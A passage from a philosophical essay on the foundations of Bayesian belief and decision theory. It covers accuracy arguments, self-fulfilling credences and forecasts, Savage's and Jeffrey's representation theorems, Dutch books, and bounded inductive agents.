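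Her lowest possible penalty is therefore 0.25, which she gets with credences that add up to 1.5. If she is coherent, y must equal 1 − x, so her penalty is 2x² when x is 0.5 or more and 2(1 − x)² otherwise. Her lowest penalty is then 0.50, which she gets by giving each claim 0.5. Campbell-Moore averages the squares instead of adding them, which halves both penalties but doesn't change which is lower.

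This does not contradict the dominance theorem, as a comparison of three pairs shows:

| Credence in P | Credence in not-P | Penalty if P is true | Penalty if P is false | Penalty if she adopts the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second pair is more accurate than the first whether P is true or false, as the theorem requires. But if she switches to the second pair, she makes P true, and her penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.125. Dominance is a reason to switch only if switching doesn't change whether P is true.

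The case also creates a conflict between coherence and self-knowledge. Suppose she is coherent and always certain of her own credences. If her credence in P is at least 0.5, she is certain that it is, and therefore certain that P is false, so coherence requires her credence in P to be 0. If it is below 0.5, she is certain that P is true, so coherence requires it to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a coherent agent must be unsure or mistaken about her own credences. This would be odd in an ideal reasoner, but a situated agent may have no perfect way to measure her credences.

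Van Fraassen's argument for coherence from calibration also runs into trouble. As Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, the argument starts from the idea that it is good for credences to match the frequency of truths. In a companion paper, Caie considers claims like P. If an agent gives such claims a credence below 0.5, all of them are true, and if she gives them 0.5 or more, none are. No credence she gives them, coherent or not, can match the frequency of truths.

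### Is Caie's standard a good one?

Campbell-Moore replies that Caie's standard recommends things much stranger than incoherence. Suppose the agent also has a credence in "P and P". Only her credence in P itself affects the facts, so her most accurate choice is 0.5 in P and zero in "P and P", even though the two claims are logically equivalent. The standard can also recommend negative credences, unless something else rules them out.

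Its advice also depends on how one measures accuracy. Campbell-Moore defines a claim that is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if her credence in it is at most 0.55 and her credence in its negation is at least 0.2. By the Brier score, the best pair is 0.55 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation, with a penalty of 0.2425, compared with 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and zero. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, reverses this order. Its penalty for a credence c is −ln(c) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false, so the first pair gets 0.82 and the second gets 0.69. When the facts are fixed, the choice of measure makes no difference to the theorem, because both scores rule out exactly the incoherent credences.

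These are good reasons to doubt that Caie has found the right general standard for belief, but they leave open what the agent should believe about P. Campbell-Moore suggests that she should use her current credences to estimate the accuracy of possible credences. If she has credence 0.5 in P and knows it, she can tell that P is false, so credence 0 looks best. Once she has credence 0, she can tell that P is true, so 1 looks best. Once she has credence 1, she can tell that P is false, so 0 looks best again.

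She could escape this cycle by having a set of credences instead of a single number. The set containing 0 and 1 is stable, since her reasoning turns each member into the other. Campbell-Moore argues that it is desirable to have credences that look best when judged by those same credences, and allowing sets makes this possible here. But someone whose credence in P is both 0 and 1 has hardly any opinion about P, so her credence no longer serves most of its purpose.

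Betting does not settle the matter either, because a bookmaker who knows her credence in P can win every time, like the bookmaker who understood the drivers. Campbell-Moore concludes that she should not bet according to her credences in this situation.

### A false belief that improves accuracy

Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) contains cases that threaten the link between belief and evidence, even for coherent agents. In one, a woman in a garden can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out.

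Suppose she believes that there is a child in front of her, as she can see. The best she can do for the other ten children is credence 0.5 in each coming out, which has a penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in all. If she instead denies that there is a child in front of her, she gets a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but she can be certain about the other ten and get no penalty for them. Denying what she can see therefore makes her more accurate overall, with a total penalty of 1 instead of 2.5, and her credences are coherent either way.

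Most people would say that she should believe what she sees. Greaves compared several versions of decision theory for belief, including causal versions, based on what a credence would cause, and evidential versions, based on what it would be evidence for. She found that one of the causal versions handled most of her puzzle cases well, but none of the theories gave the intuitive answer in cases like the garden.

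Pettigrew has developed a thorough account of rational belief as aiming at accuracy. A defender of this view can accept the result and say that the woman should deny that the child is there, since doing so will make her more accurate. This is consistent, but it leaves the defender with difficulty explaining why beliefs should fit the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, someone who values only accuracy must either derive the other apparent virtues of belief from it or deny that they are virtues. In the garden, fitting the evidence makes the woman less accurate, so its value can't be derived from accuracy.

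Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein try to avoid this choice in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019). They distinguish evaluating a state of belief from evaluating the act of adopting it. We want acts to change the world for the better, but we want beliefs to fit the world as it is. Coming to deny that the child is there may therefore be a useful act, but the resulting belief is bad because the child is there. This seems to me the best reply to Greaves. It also removes Caie's reason for recommending incoherence, which depends on counting a benefit that the agent gets by changing the facts.

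Their distinction doesn't give the agent a good credence in P. Whatever credence she has, some other credence would fit the resulting facts better. For each fixed way the world might be, the dominance theorem still applies, and some coherent pair of credences fits better than her incoherent pair. But adopting that pair may change the facts so that it no longer fits them. The theorem can still show that an incoherent belief is flawed, but adopting the coherent pair may not make her more accurate.

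Joyce has proposed that rational credences should be ratifiable, meaning roughly that someone who has them should expect them to be the most accurate. If Alice's boss instead promotes her with a chance of 1 − x when her credence is x, as in Greaves's original example, her only ratifiable credence is 0.5. In another of Greaves's cases, a man's chance of leaping over a chasm equals his credence that he will succeed, so every credence is ratifiable. Caie's agent has no ratifiable credence if she knows what she believes. Ratifiability also doesn't explain what is wrong in the garden case, since a woman who is certain that there is no child in front of her thinks that her certainty is accurate. Explaining her mistake takes a separate requirement to respect the evidence.

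### When a forecast can come true

People's reactions to a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect with a function f. If a forecaster announces a probability p, the event's probability becomes f(p). She can therefore publish a correct forecast only if f has a fixed point, which is a value of p where f(p) = p.

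The traffic forecaster had no fixed point when all the drivers switched at one half, because the chance of a jam dropped from 1 to zero there. Suppose instead that the drivers switch at slightly different figures, so that the chance is 1 for announcements up to 0.4, then falls linearly to zero at 0.6. Between those figures, f(p) = 3 − 5p, so if she announces 0.5, the chance of a jam is 0.5 and her forecast is correct.

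If f is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a correct announcement for any finite number of outcomes. With two outcomes, f(p) cannot be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1, so if the graph of f has no jumps, it must meet the line y = p somewhere.

The theorem does not give her a way to find the fixed point. If she starts at 0.52 and keeps replacing her announced probability with the chance it produces, she gets 0.4 and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If the drivers do react suddenly, no single published probability will be correct, though randomizing can solve similar problems in games and in repeated forecasting.

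There may also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. In their example,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out to be correct. All three describe the readers' response equally well, but they lead to very different outcomes for the bank. A forecaster who cares only about being correct has no reason to prefer one to another.

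### Rewarding forecasters who influence the outcome

Even when an honest forecast exists, a strictly proper score may not reward it. Suppose that after the traffic forecaster announces p, the chance of a jam is (1 − p)/2. The announcement equals the resulting chance only at 1/3, where her expected Brier penalty on the claim that the bridge will jam is about 0.222. If she announces 0.375, the chance falls to 0.3125 and her expected penalty is about 0.219. She gets a better expected score by exaggerating the danger because, although her forecast is slightly wrong, it makes a jam less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

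Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper score, even if the world responds only weakly to the forecast and there is exactly one fixed point. They also show that if a smooth response is chosen at random, then under fairly mild conditions the probability is zero that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point at which every outcome has some chance.

The error does have limits. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that is correct. If L measures how strongly the world responds to a change in the forecast, K how steeply G can rise, and γ how sharply it curves at the least, then the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities is at most

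L × K / γ

For the Brier score with two outcomes, the announced probability is therefore wrong by at most L/2. The drivers in the last example have L = 0.5, so the forecaster's error could have been as large as 25 percentage points, but it was only about 6. If L is below 1, there is a single fixed point, and the forecast's distance from it is at most the bound above divided by 1 − L.

In the bank example, a forecaster who wanted only a good score would help to cause the run. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, and so does an honest forecast of 90%. But if she announces that a run is certain, its probability becomes 94.6%, and her expected penalty is only 0.054. No other announcement has a lower expected penalty.

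For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed score can make the error as small as one likes, provided that one knows a limit on how strongly the world will respond. But such a score makes accuracy far more important near some probabilities than near others. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, accuracy is more than 100,000 times as important near 2/3 as near 1/2 under their score. They prove that every score with such a small error has a similar imbalance. For three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

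They also ran simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses. Across 948 cases, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. We can't infer from these toy models how much influence real forecasters have, but the results suggest that the errors need not be negligible.

Their alternative is to stop rewarding the forecaster for her influence. They hold the resulting probabilities fixed, ask which forecast would score best against them, and repeat the process with the new forecast. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point, because a strictly proper score rewards honesty when the probabilities are fixed. A prediction market can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much. Konek and Levinstein's defence of the woman in the garden similarly holds that a belief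 should get credit for fitting the facts but not for changing them. Neither approach can produce a correct forecast where no fixed point exists.

Other researchers have tried changing the scoring rule or the question the forecaster is asked. In a model with two outcomes, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that do deter it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* considers forecasts conditional on some further fact. For example, the traffic forecaster could announce the chance of a jam given heavy traffic and the chance given light traffic. If her announcement affects the bridge only by changing the amount of traffic, both conditional chances stay the same whatever she announces, so even perverse drivers cannot prevent her from being correct.

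The forecaster might still have a reason to mislead drivers. Suppose heavy traffic jams the bridge half the time and light traffic jams it 5% of the time. An honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 in heavy traffic and about 0.05 in light traffic. If she can keep drivers at home by exaggerating the chance of a jam in heavy traffic, she will usually escape any penalty for the exaggeration, because the traffic will be light.

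## Arguments from rational choice and from axioms for belief

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage started from a person's preferences, rather than from betting prices or the accuracy of her credences. He proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as though she had coherent credences and maximized expected utility. A result's utility is a number that measures how much she values it, and expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by her credences.

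Theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. Savage's version avoids the circularity Demski complained about because it derives both the laws of probability and expected utility from one set of axioms.

### How preferences reveal credences

Suppose the traffic forecaster would rather have $10 if the bridge jams than $10 if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row. Savage takes this to mean that she finds a jam more probable than two heads. A longer run of tosses gives a more precise figure. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, which she thinks equally likely. If she would rather bet on a jam than on any 307 of them, but would rather bet on any 308 than on a jam, her credence in a jam is about 0.30. Instead of assuming that she has a coin, Savage adopted an axiom that guarantees events fine enough to measure her credence in the same way.

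Once we know an agent's credences, we can infer her utilities from her preferences among gambles. If she is indifferent between an evening at home and a gamble with a 70% chance of a concert and a 30% chance of sitting in traffic, then her utility for the evening at home is 70% of the way from her utility for traffic to her utility for the concert.

The theorem shows only that she chooses as though she had these credences. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that other numbers fit her preferences equally well. If we stretch her credences onto a scale from 1 to 10 and adjust the formula for expected utility to match, we predict the same choices with numbers that break the laws of probability. Defenders can reply that probabilities give the simplest description. But simplicity is a reason for theorists to describe her this way, and it doesn't explain why she should be coherent.

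### Savage's omelet

Savage's model has three components. A state describes everything relevant that the agent does not control. A consequence is anything that might happen to her and that she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

In Savage's own example, a man has to finish an omelet that his wife started. She has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

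| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Discard it | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |

The table has six different consequences and two states, so there are 6 × 6, or 36, functions from states to consequences. The man can perform only three of them, but Savage's proof requires him to have preferences among all 36.

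Six of these are constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018) point out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that one constant act makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. The man can perhaps imagine this miracle, but he also has to rank it alongside his real options. Savage's proof needs constant acts, but none of his axioms states that they exist. He also assumes that the man can combine any two acts, following one if the egg is good and the other if it is rotten.

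Savage did state seven postulates, which differ a good deal in how much they have to do with rationality:

| Postulate | Requirement | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive | Transitivity is normative, completeness is disputed |
| P2 | Her preference between two acts depends only on the states where they differ (the sure-thing principle) | Normative, but disputed |
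| P3 | She ranks consequences the same way whatever event has occurred | Partly a rule for describing consequences |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Normative, given P3 |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between everything | Harmless |
| P6 | She can divide the states so finely that changing an act on any one piece never reverses a strict preference | Structural |
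| P7 | An act at least as good as every consequence of a second act is at least as good as the second act | Plausible, but needed only for acts with infinitely many consequences |

Savage himself broke the sure-thing principle when the economist Maurice Allais put some choices to him in Paris. He decided he had made a mistake and changed his answers. Others who give Savage's original answers keep them, often because they think certainty has a value of its own.

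P6 and the constant acts have even less support. P6 requires infinitely many events, and nobody loses anything by distinguishing fewer. Demski puts completeness in his bottom grade as well. Many decision theorists accept gaps in someone's preferences as long as she could fill them without violating the other axioms.

### What the states leave out

No state in the omelet problem includes the man's decision to break the egg. If a state specified that he discards it, the act of breaking it would have no sensible consequence in that state. The agent's actions therefore lie outside the world she describes, like the button presses of the game player Alexei.

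She must also list all the states before she chooses. According to Gaifman and Liu, Savage gave his ideal person unlimited powers of deduction and noted that such a person should know the answer to every decidable mathematical question. The digit of pi that the forecaster priced earlier is therefore 7 in every state.

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, identifies three further conditions on how an agent describes her decision. Each state must determine what each act leads to, the states must not depend on which act she chooses, and the value of a consequence must not depend on the state. The last two can easily fail when someone is deciding whether to buy health insurance. She may take less care of her health once she is insured, and money may be worth more to her if she is ill.

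Redescribing the problem to fix this creates new difficulties. If she adds her health to the consequences, she can no longer have the same consequence in sickness and in health, which a constant act requires. If she divides the states according to everything that connects insurance with health, she needs a list of factors that few people could draw up. Bradley also notes that the conditions are in tension, because states can more easily determine vague consequences, but detailed ones are easier to value.

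The forecaster whose announcements affect the traffic has a similar problem. A defender of Savage could let each state describe how drivers would respond to every possible announcement, so that the announcement is an ordinary act and the states no longer depend on it. This is a good reply when other people react to what she does, but it doesn't help when the facts depend on her credences, because in Savage's theory her credences are not acts that she chooses.

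### Small worlds

Savage did not expect people to plan their whole lives in this way. Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Binmore takes a small world to be one in which the agent can examine in advance every situation she might face.

On Binmore's reading, Savage's agent begins with gut feelings. She considers each course that events might take and asks what she would believe after it. If twenty pieces of news could each turn out either way, she has more than a million combinations to think through. Her answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them, relying more on those she trusts, until they are consistent. The prior she ends up with summarizes these adjusted beliefs, and she can recover each one by conditioning instead of having to remember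 it.

Binmore uses this against the view that rationality always requires Savage's axioms. Its supporters start with a prior and deduce later beliefs from it. This reverses Savage's procedure and leaves them without a good account of where the prior comes from. Binmore compares them to people who think Euclid's geometry must hold on the surface of the earth because it works in a field. He does not object to Bayesian methods in game theory, where the rules define a small world, or in statistics when similar priors have worked before.

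Bradley instead reads Savage as designing the theory for a grand world, in which states and consequences include everything the agent cares about, and then arguing that it also works for coarser descriptions that share certain properties with the full one. The difference between the two readings matters less to a situated agent than it might seem, because she cannot write out the grand world, which contains her, and she cannot check that her small world shares the required properties without knowing something about the grand one.

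A Bayesian may answer that full consistency is still an ideal worth approaching. Binmore doubts that approaching it is always an improvement. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Giving up one to restore consistency would make their predictions worse.

### Putting the act into the world

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey dropped Savage's division between states, consequences and acts. He treated all three as propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this approach. Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of an act A is

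V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

where the Sᵢ are the ways things might turn out. The probabilities depend on A, so the insurance problem needs no redescription. Suppose the buyer has a 12% chance of falling ill if she is insured and a 10% chance if she is not. If being insured is worth 90 in health and 60 in sickness, insurance has a desirability of 86.4. If being uninsured is worth 100 in health and −100 in sickness, going without has a desirability of 80, so she should buy the insurance.

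This suits a situated agent better than Savage's model. Her choice is one of the facts she has beliefs about, and she never has to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields a good omelet even if the egg is rotten. Bolker's theorem also doesn't need complete descriptions of the world, because he assumes that she can always divide a proposition further. That assumption is structural too, because it gives her infinitely many propositions.

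The main axiom is averaging. If an agent prefers A to B, and A and B cannot both be true, then "A or B" must rank between them. Bolker needs another axiom to ensure that propositions keep the same relative weight in different comparisons. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom has no appeal to anyone who does not already think in terms of probabilities.

The main loss is that her preferences no longer determine her credences. Suppose the forecaster has credence 0.30 in a jam, which she values at −7, and 0.70 in a clear bridge, which she values at 3. Her expected value is zero. Now multiply her credence in every proposition by 1 + V/21, where V is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor:

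| | Original credence | Original desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge jams | 0.30 | −7 | 0.20 | −10.5 |
| Bridge stays clear | 0.70 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.625 |

Both descriptions are coherent and rank every proposition the same way, so we cannot tell from her preferences whether her credence in a jam is 0.30 or 0.20. The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Joyce removes it by adding axioms for belief, which concern which propositions she finds more probable, but then choice alone no longer supports her credences.

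### Credences about one's own choice

Jeffrey's formula uses credences conditional on the act. The usual definition of such a credence divides by P(A), so the agent needs a credence in A, the act she is now deciding on. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that nobody can have a credence in an act while deliberating about it. Suppose a woman deciding whether to take the bus pays 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if she takes the bus. She can collect the dollar by taking the bus, so the price she paid is little evidence of how confident she was that she would take it. Levi added that if she is certain she will not take the bus, taking it is no longer one of her options.

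Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Hájek disagree, and hold that an agent can have credences about what she will do even while she is deciding. Her friends can have such credences, and she can have them about what she will do tomorrow, so it would be odd if she lost this ability at the moment of choosing. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way of measuring these credences. A situated agent also has a particular reason to want them, because without them her picture of the world leaves out her own choice.

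Too much self-knowledge can still cause trouble. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that can take 50 cents or a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, takes the 50 cents, and is otherwise empty. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program does, and therefore what the box contains. But whichever option the program takes, the other is worth more, so no agent facing this problem can know the value of both options and always choose the better one.

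Until the agent is certain of taking the 50 cents, Jeffrey's formula seems to give a sensible answer, since the box is empty whenever the agent takes it. Once the agent is certain, its credence in taking the box is zero, and calculating any credence conditional on taking the box requires dividing by zero. Hájek has argued on other grounds that we should treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The agent could then have a credence about what happens if it takes the box, but this would not determine what that credence should be.

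### Three ways to ask less of the agent

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's model and weaken two of its assumptions. Savage had to assume that the agent can combine infinitely many events into one, which gives her at least as many events as there are real numbers. They prove that his axioms still yield a unique probability without this assumption, so their agent needs only a countable collection of events. Savage also assumed that there is a constant act for every consequence, while they assume only two constant acts, one better than the other.

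They then measure the utilities of other consequences without assigning those consequences to states where they can't occur. Let the two constant acts be the status quo, with utility 0, and the prize, with utility 1. Suppose the man has credence 0.9 that the sixth egg is good, and considers an act that gives him a six-egg omelet if it is good and the status quo if it is rotten. If he finds this exactly as attractive as getting the prize on some event within "the egg is good" that has credence 0.6, and the status quo otherwise, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

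The result covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which is enough for any real decision. It removes the miracles, which answers one of the best objections to Savage. But Gaifman and Liu deliberately leave their agent with unlimited deductive power, and the states still don't include her acts.

Other theorists let the list of states change. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that an agent who discovers new possibilities should keep the ratios between her old credences. Suppose the forecaster has credence 0.30 in a jam and 0.70 in a clear bridge, and then realizes that the city might close the bridge. If she assigns a credence of 0.10 to closure, her other credences fall to 0.27 and 0.63. Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism, because conditioning on the bridge being open would restore her original credences.

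*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends this idea to an agent whose concepts of both states and consequences can change. For example, a planner siting a nuclear power plant may never think of a tsunami, or may think of one without distinguishing the directions it could come from. Dietrich gives six axioms under which the agent maximizes expected utility at every stage, keeps the ratios between the credences that the change leaves unaffected, and rescales her utilities. If her awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

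The rule does not determine how much credence a new possibility should get. Keeping the old ratios is also questionable. If the forecaster finds out that her bridge is a drawbridge, she discovers a new possibility but also gains a reason to expect more jams. Binmore thinks that an agent should think again after a real surprise, and that this could lead to almost any conclusion. A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps, in which the agent first makes room for the new possibility and then learns from the discovery. This saves the rule, but leaves most of the important reasoning to the second step. Dietrich's model also describes the agent's limited concepts by comparing them with a complete list of objective states, which only the theorist has.

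Bradley thinks Bayesian decision theory is correct for an agent who has considered everything relevant and reached a definite opinion about it. He considers it inapplicable to everyone else, though not false. He builds what he calls "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded" on Jeffrey's framework because that framework makes fewer demands on how people describe their decisions. His agents may lack opinions, form new ones and withdraw old ones, and they may use sets of probabilities where one number would be too precise.

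He looks for the foundations of this in preferences that the agent could complete without inconsistency. Requiring this is much more reasonable than requiring complete preferences, since she does not have to complete them. But she may not be able to tell whether her preferences meet the requirement. A finite set of credences can be part of a coherent whole only if it is not open to a Dutch book, and no fast method is known for detecting Dutch books in general.

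### Cox's theorem and Wald's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for the laws of probability without mentioning choice. He assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers, that logically equivalent claims get the same number, that belief in not-A depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A. With some assumptions about smoothness, he concluded that any such system is probability theory on a different scale. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a counterexample with only twelve possible worlds, in which degrees of belief satisfy Cox's assumptions but no rescaling turns them into probabilities. Cox's proof relies on an equation that must hold across a continuous range of numbers, and an agent with finitely many beliefs doesn't have enough to guarantee this. Theorists can restore the theorem by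 assuming a richer set of claims, but this is another structural axiom, and it is least plausible for agents with limited capacity.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from his work on statistics in the 1940s, has a better claim to Demski's top grade. Suppose a driver can take a bridge, which takes 40 minutes if it jams and 10 if it is clear, or a tunnel, which always takes 20. A ferry takes 35 minutes when the bridge jams and 18 when it is clear. Tossing a coin to choose between the bridge and the tunnel takes 30 minutes on average if the bridge jams and 15 if it is clear, so it beats the ferry in both states. No credence in a jam would make the ferry the best choice. Wald proved that with finitely many states, and under mild conditions, every rule that no other rule dominates is best by some prior. Ignoring the theorem leads to a real loss, even for someone who never accepts a bet.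 But Wald compares rules state by state, and he takes as given how likely each observation is in each state. If every driver follows the same rule, the choice of rule affects whether the bridge jams, so the comparison fails in the same way as the accuracy argument.

### Demski's attempt to derive the axioms from losses

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), Demski tried to justify as much of decision theory as he could with Dutch-book-style arguments. An agent has preferences among propositions, and a bookmaker adds imaginary money and imaginary contracts that pay if some proposition is true. The bookmaker offers a series of trades, then tests propositions to see which contracts pay. The agent regrets a game if it is no better off than it would have been without trading. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy that leaves the agent with regret however the tests come out,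 and with a strict loss in at least one case.

For example, someone who prefers "tea or coffee" both to tea and to coffee violates Jeffrey's averaging axiom. The bookmaker starts her with whichever drink she likes better and charges her a penny to switch to "tea or coffee". He then checks which of the two it is. She ends up with one of the drinks and a penny less, so she would have done better to keep what she had. If she instead ranks "tea or coffee" below both drinks, he starts her with "tea or coffee" and charges her a penny to switch to the drink she likes less. Without the trade she would have had one of the two drinks anyway, liked it at least as much, and kept the penny.

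Demski used similar strategies to derive transitivity, the laws of probability and the expected utility rule. He also proved the converse, that an agent whose preferences fit such probabilities and utilities can extend those preferences to money and contracts without being open to a generalized Dutch book. The result is a version of Jeffrey's theory in which utilities may be infinitely small or infinitely large, and every proposition that is not a contradiction gets a probability above zero, though perhaps an infinitely small one.

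He had hoped for a more interesting generalization, and he was uneasy about several parts of the proof. The proof needs a long list of assumptions about money, and he had to adjust his definition of regret to cover trades that make a proposition true. He wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory. The agent must also judge each offer without remembering the earlier ones, so it can't notice what the bookmaker is doing and refuse to trade. In John Quiggin's regret theory, the bookmaker has to leave all earlier offers open, which blocks the usual argument for transitivity.

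The agent is also still logically omniscient, since the bookmaker may exploit it over any logical truth it doubts. Demski planned to deal with limited computing power later, but Garrabrant doubted that this would be enough. He accepted that logical uncertainty is probability theory with limited resources, which is why the weaker kind of Dutch book in logical induction had helped with it. But he denied that choice by an agent inside the world is just expected utility theory with limited resources. Even if the project succeeded, he expected it to produce preferences over worlds that contain the agent, which seemed to him far from an account of how such an agent should choose.

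Demski replied that he found the foundations of expected utility less solid than Garrabrant did, and that a single justification for both probability and utility might lead to something new. After finishing the proof, he conceded that the modest result supported Garrabrant's view. The example of the agent with the 50 cents and the box also seems to support it. The agent has trouble working out what would happen if it did something it will not do, and making its preferences more consistent does not give it that information.

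### Learning to choose without knowing what would have happened

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining rewards only for the options that the agent takes. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. These might be all the hypotheses that a computer can evaluate within some time limit.

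An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it satisfies two requirements. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward) has a limit of at most 0 as the number of rounds T grows

The agent must also have grounds for ignoring hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get. To test a hypothesis, the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends and subtracts the promised reward from the reward it receives. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the total of these test results must fall without limit over those rounds.

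Suppose one option in each round pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount x. A Bayesian can only advise the agent to compute the digit. The new criterion is more useful. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises x. Following it always yields x, so from some point on the agent must estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.50 on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499 and so on raise this minimum toward one half. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn these amounts, which it can do only by almost always taking the digit when x is below one half and the known amount when x is above.

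Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist and that a computer can run them. In their construction, hypotheses bid in an auction. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays what it promised and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and a further theorem shows that this extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases. However, the difference can grow as slowly as one likes, and it is far smaller than the gap in computing power between AIXI and its world.

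They also prove that if some easily identified option always guarantees a given reward, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. The agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit and learns to take the 50 cents instead of the box. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to every method the agent has the resources to use, as the digits of pi seem to.

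Oesterheld and colleagues also use the choice between the box and the 50 cents to explain why regret is not their standard. An agent that takes the 50 cents every time could have had $1 from the box in each round, so by the usual measure its regret keeps growing. It could limit its regret by choosing at random, if the box could not predict the random choices. They find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing, and they show that minimizing regret can mean minimizing the reward the agent actually gets.

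When two of these agents play a game against each other, the criterion allows very different outcomes. Suppose each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Some pairs settle into nearly permanent cooperation, although each agent cares only about the current round. Other pairs end up earning barely more than the 0.3 that each player could have guaranteed by defecting. For an agent in a cooperative pair to keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises 0.8 for defecting, the other player must often defect in the rounds when the agent tests it. The tests are then a poor guide to what defecting would have earned in the other rounds.

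The criterion applies only in the limit, so it permits any behaviour over the first million rounds. It also ignores the effects of a choice on later decisions, and an agent that tests hypotheses forever may test one that does lasting damage. A more basic limitation for a foundation of belief is that the agent estimates only the reward of the option it takes, and the criterion does not require it to have coherent credences about anything else. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could guarantee coherence in the limit, as logical induction does.

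## Learning in a world that contains the learner

Bayesians have an older argument from success in learning, and unlike the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues, it covers all of an agent's credences. If the agent conditions on her evidence and her prior gives the truth positive probability, her predictions will eventually match those of someone who knew the truth from the start.

### What a true hypothesis guarantees

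Suppose the traffic forecaster thinks the chance that a new bridge jams each day is either 0.3 or 0.6. She gives the higher figure a credence of only 0.01, so her first forecast of a jam is 0.303. The higher figure is correct. After 50 days with 30 jams, conditioning has raised her credence in it to more than 0.99, and her forecast for the next day is 0.598.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result, which theorists call the merging of opinions. Let μ give the true probabilities of events, and let ξ give the agent's credences, which average the predictions of all her hypotheses. After a history h, we can measure how far apart they are by their largest disagreement about any future event E:

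D(h) = maximum over E of |ξ(E | h) − μ(E | h)|

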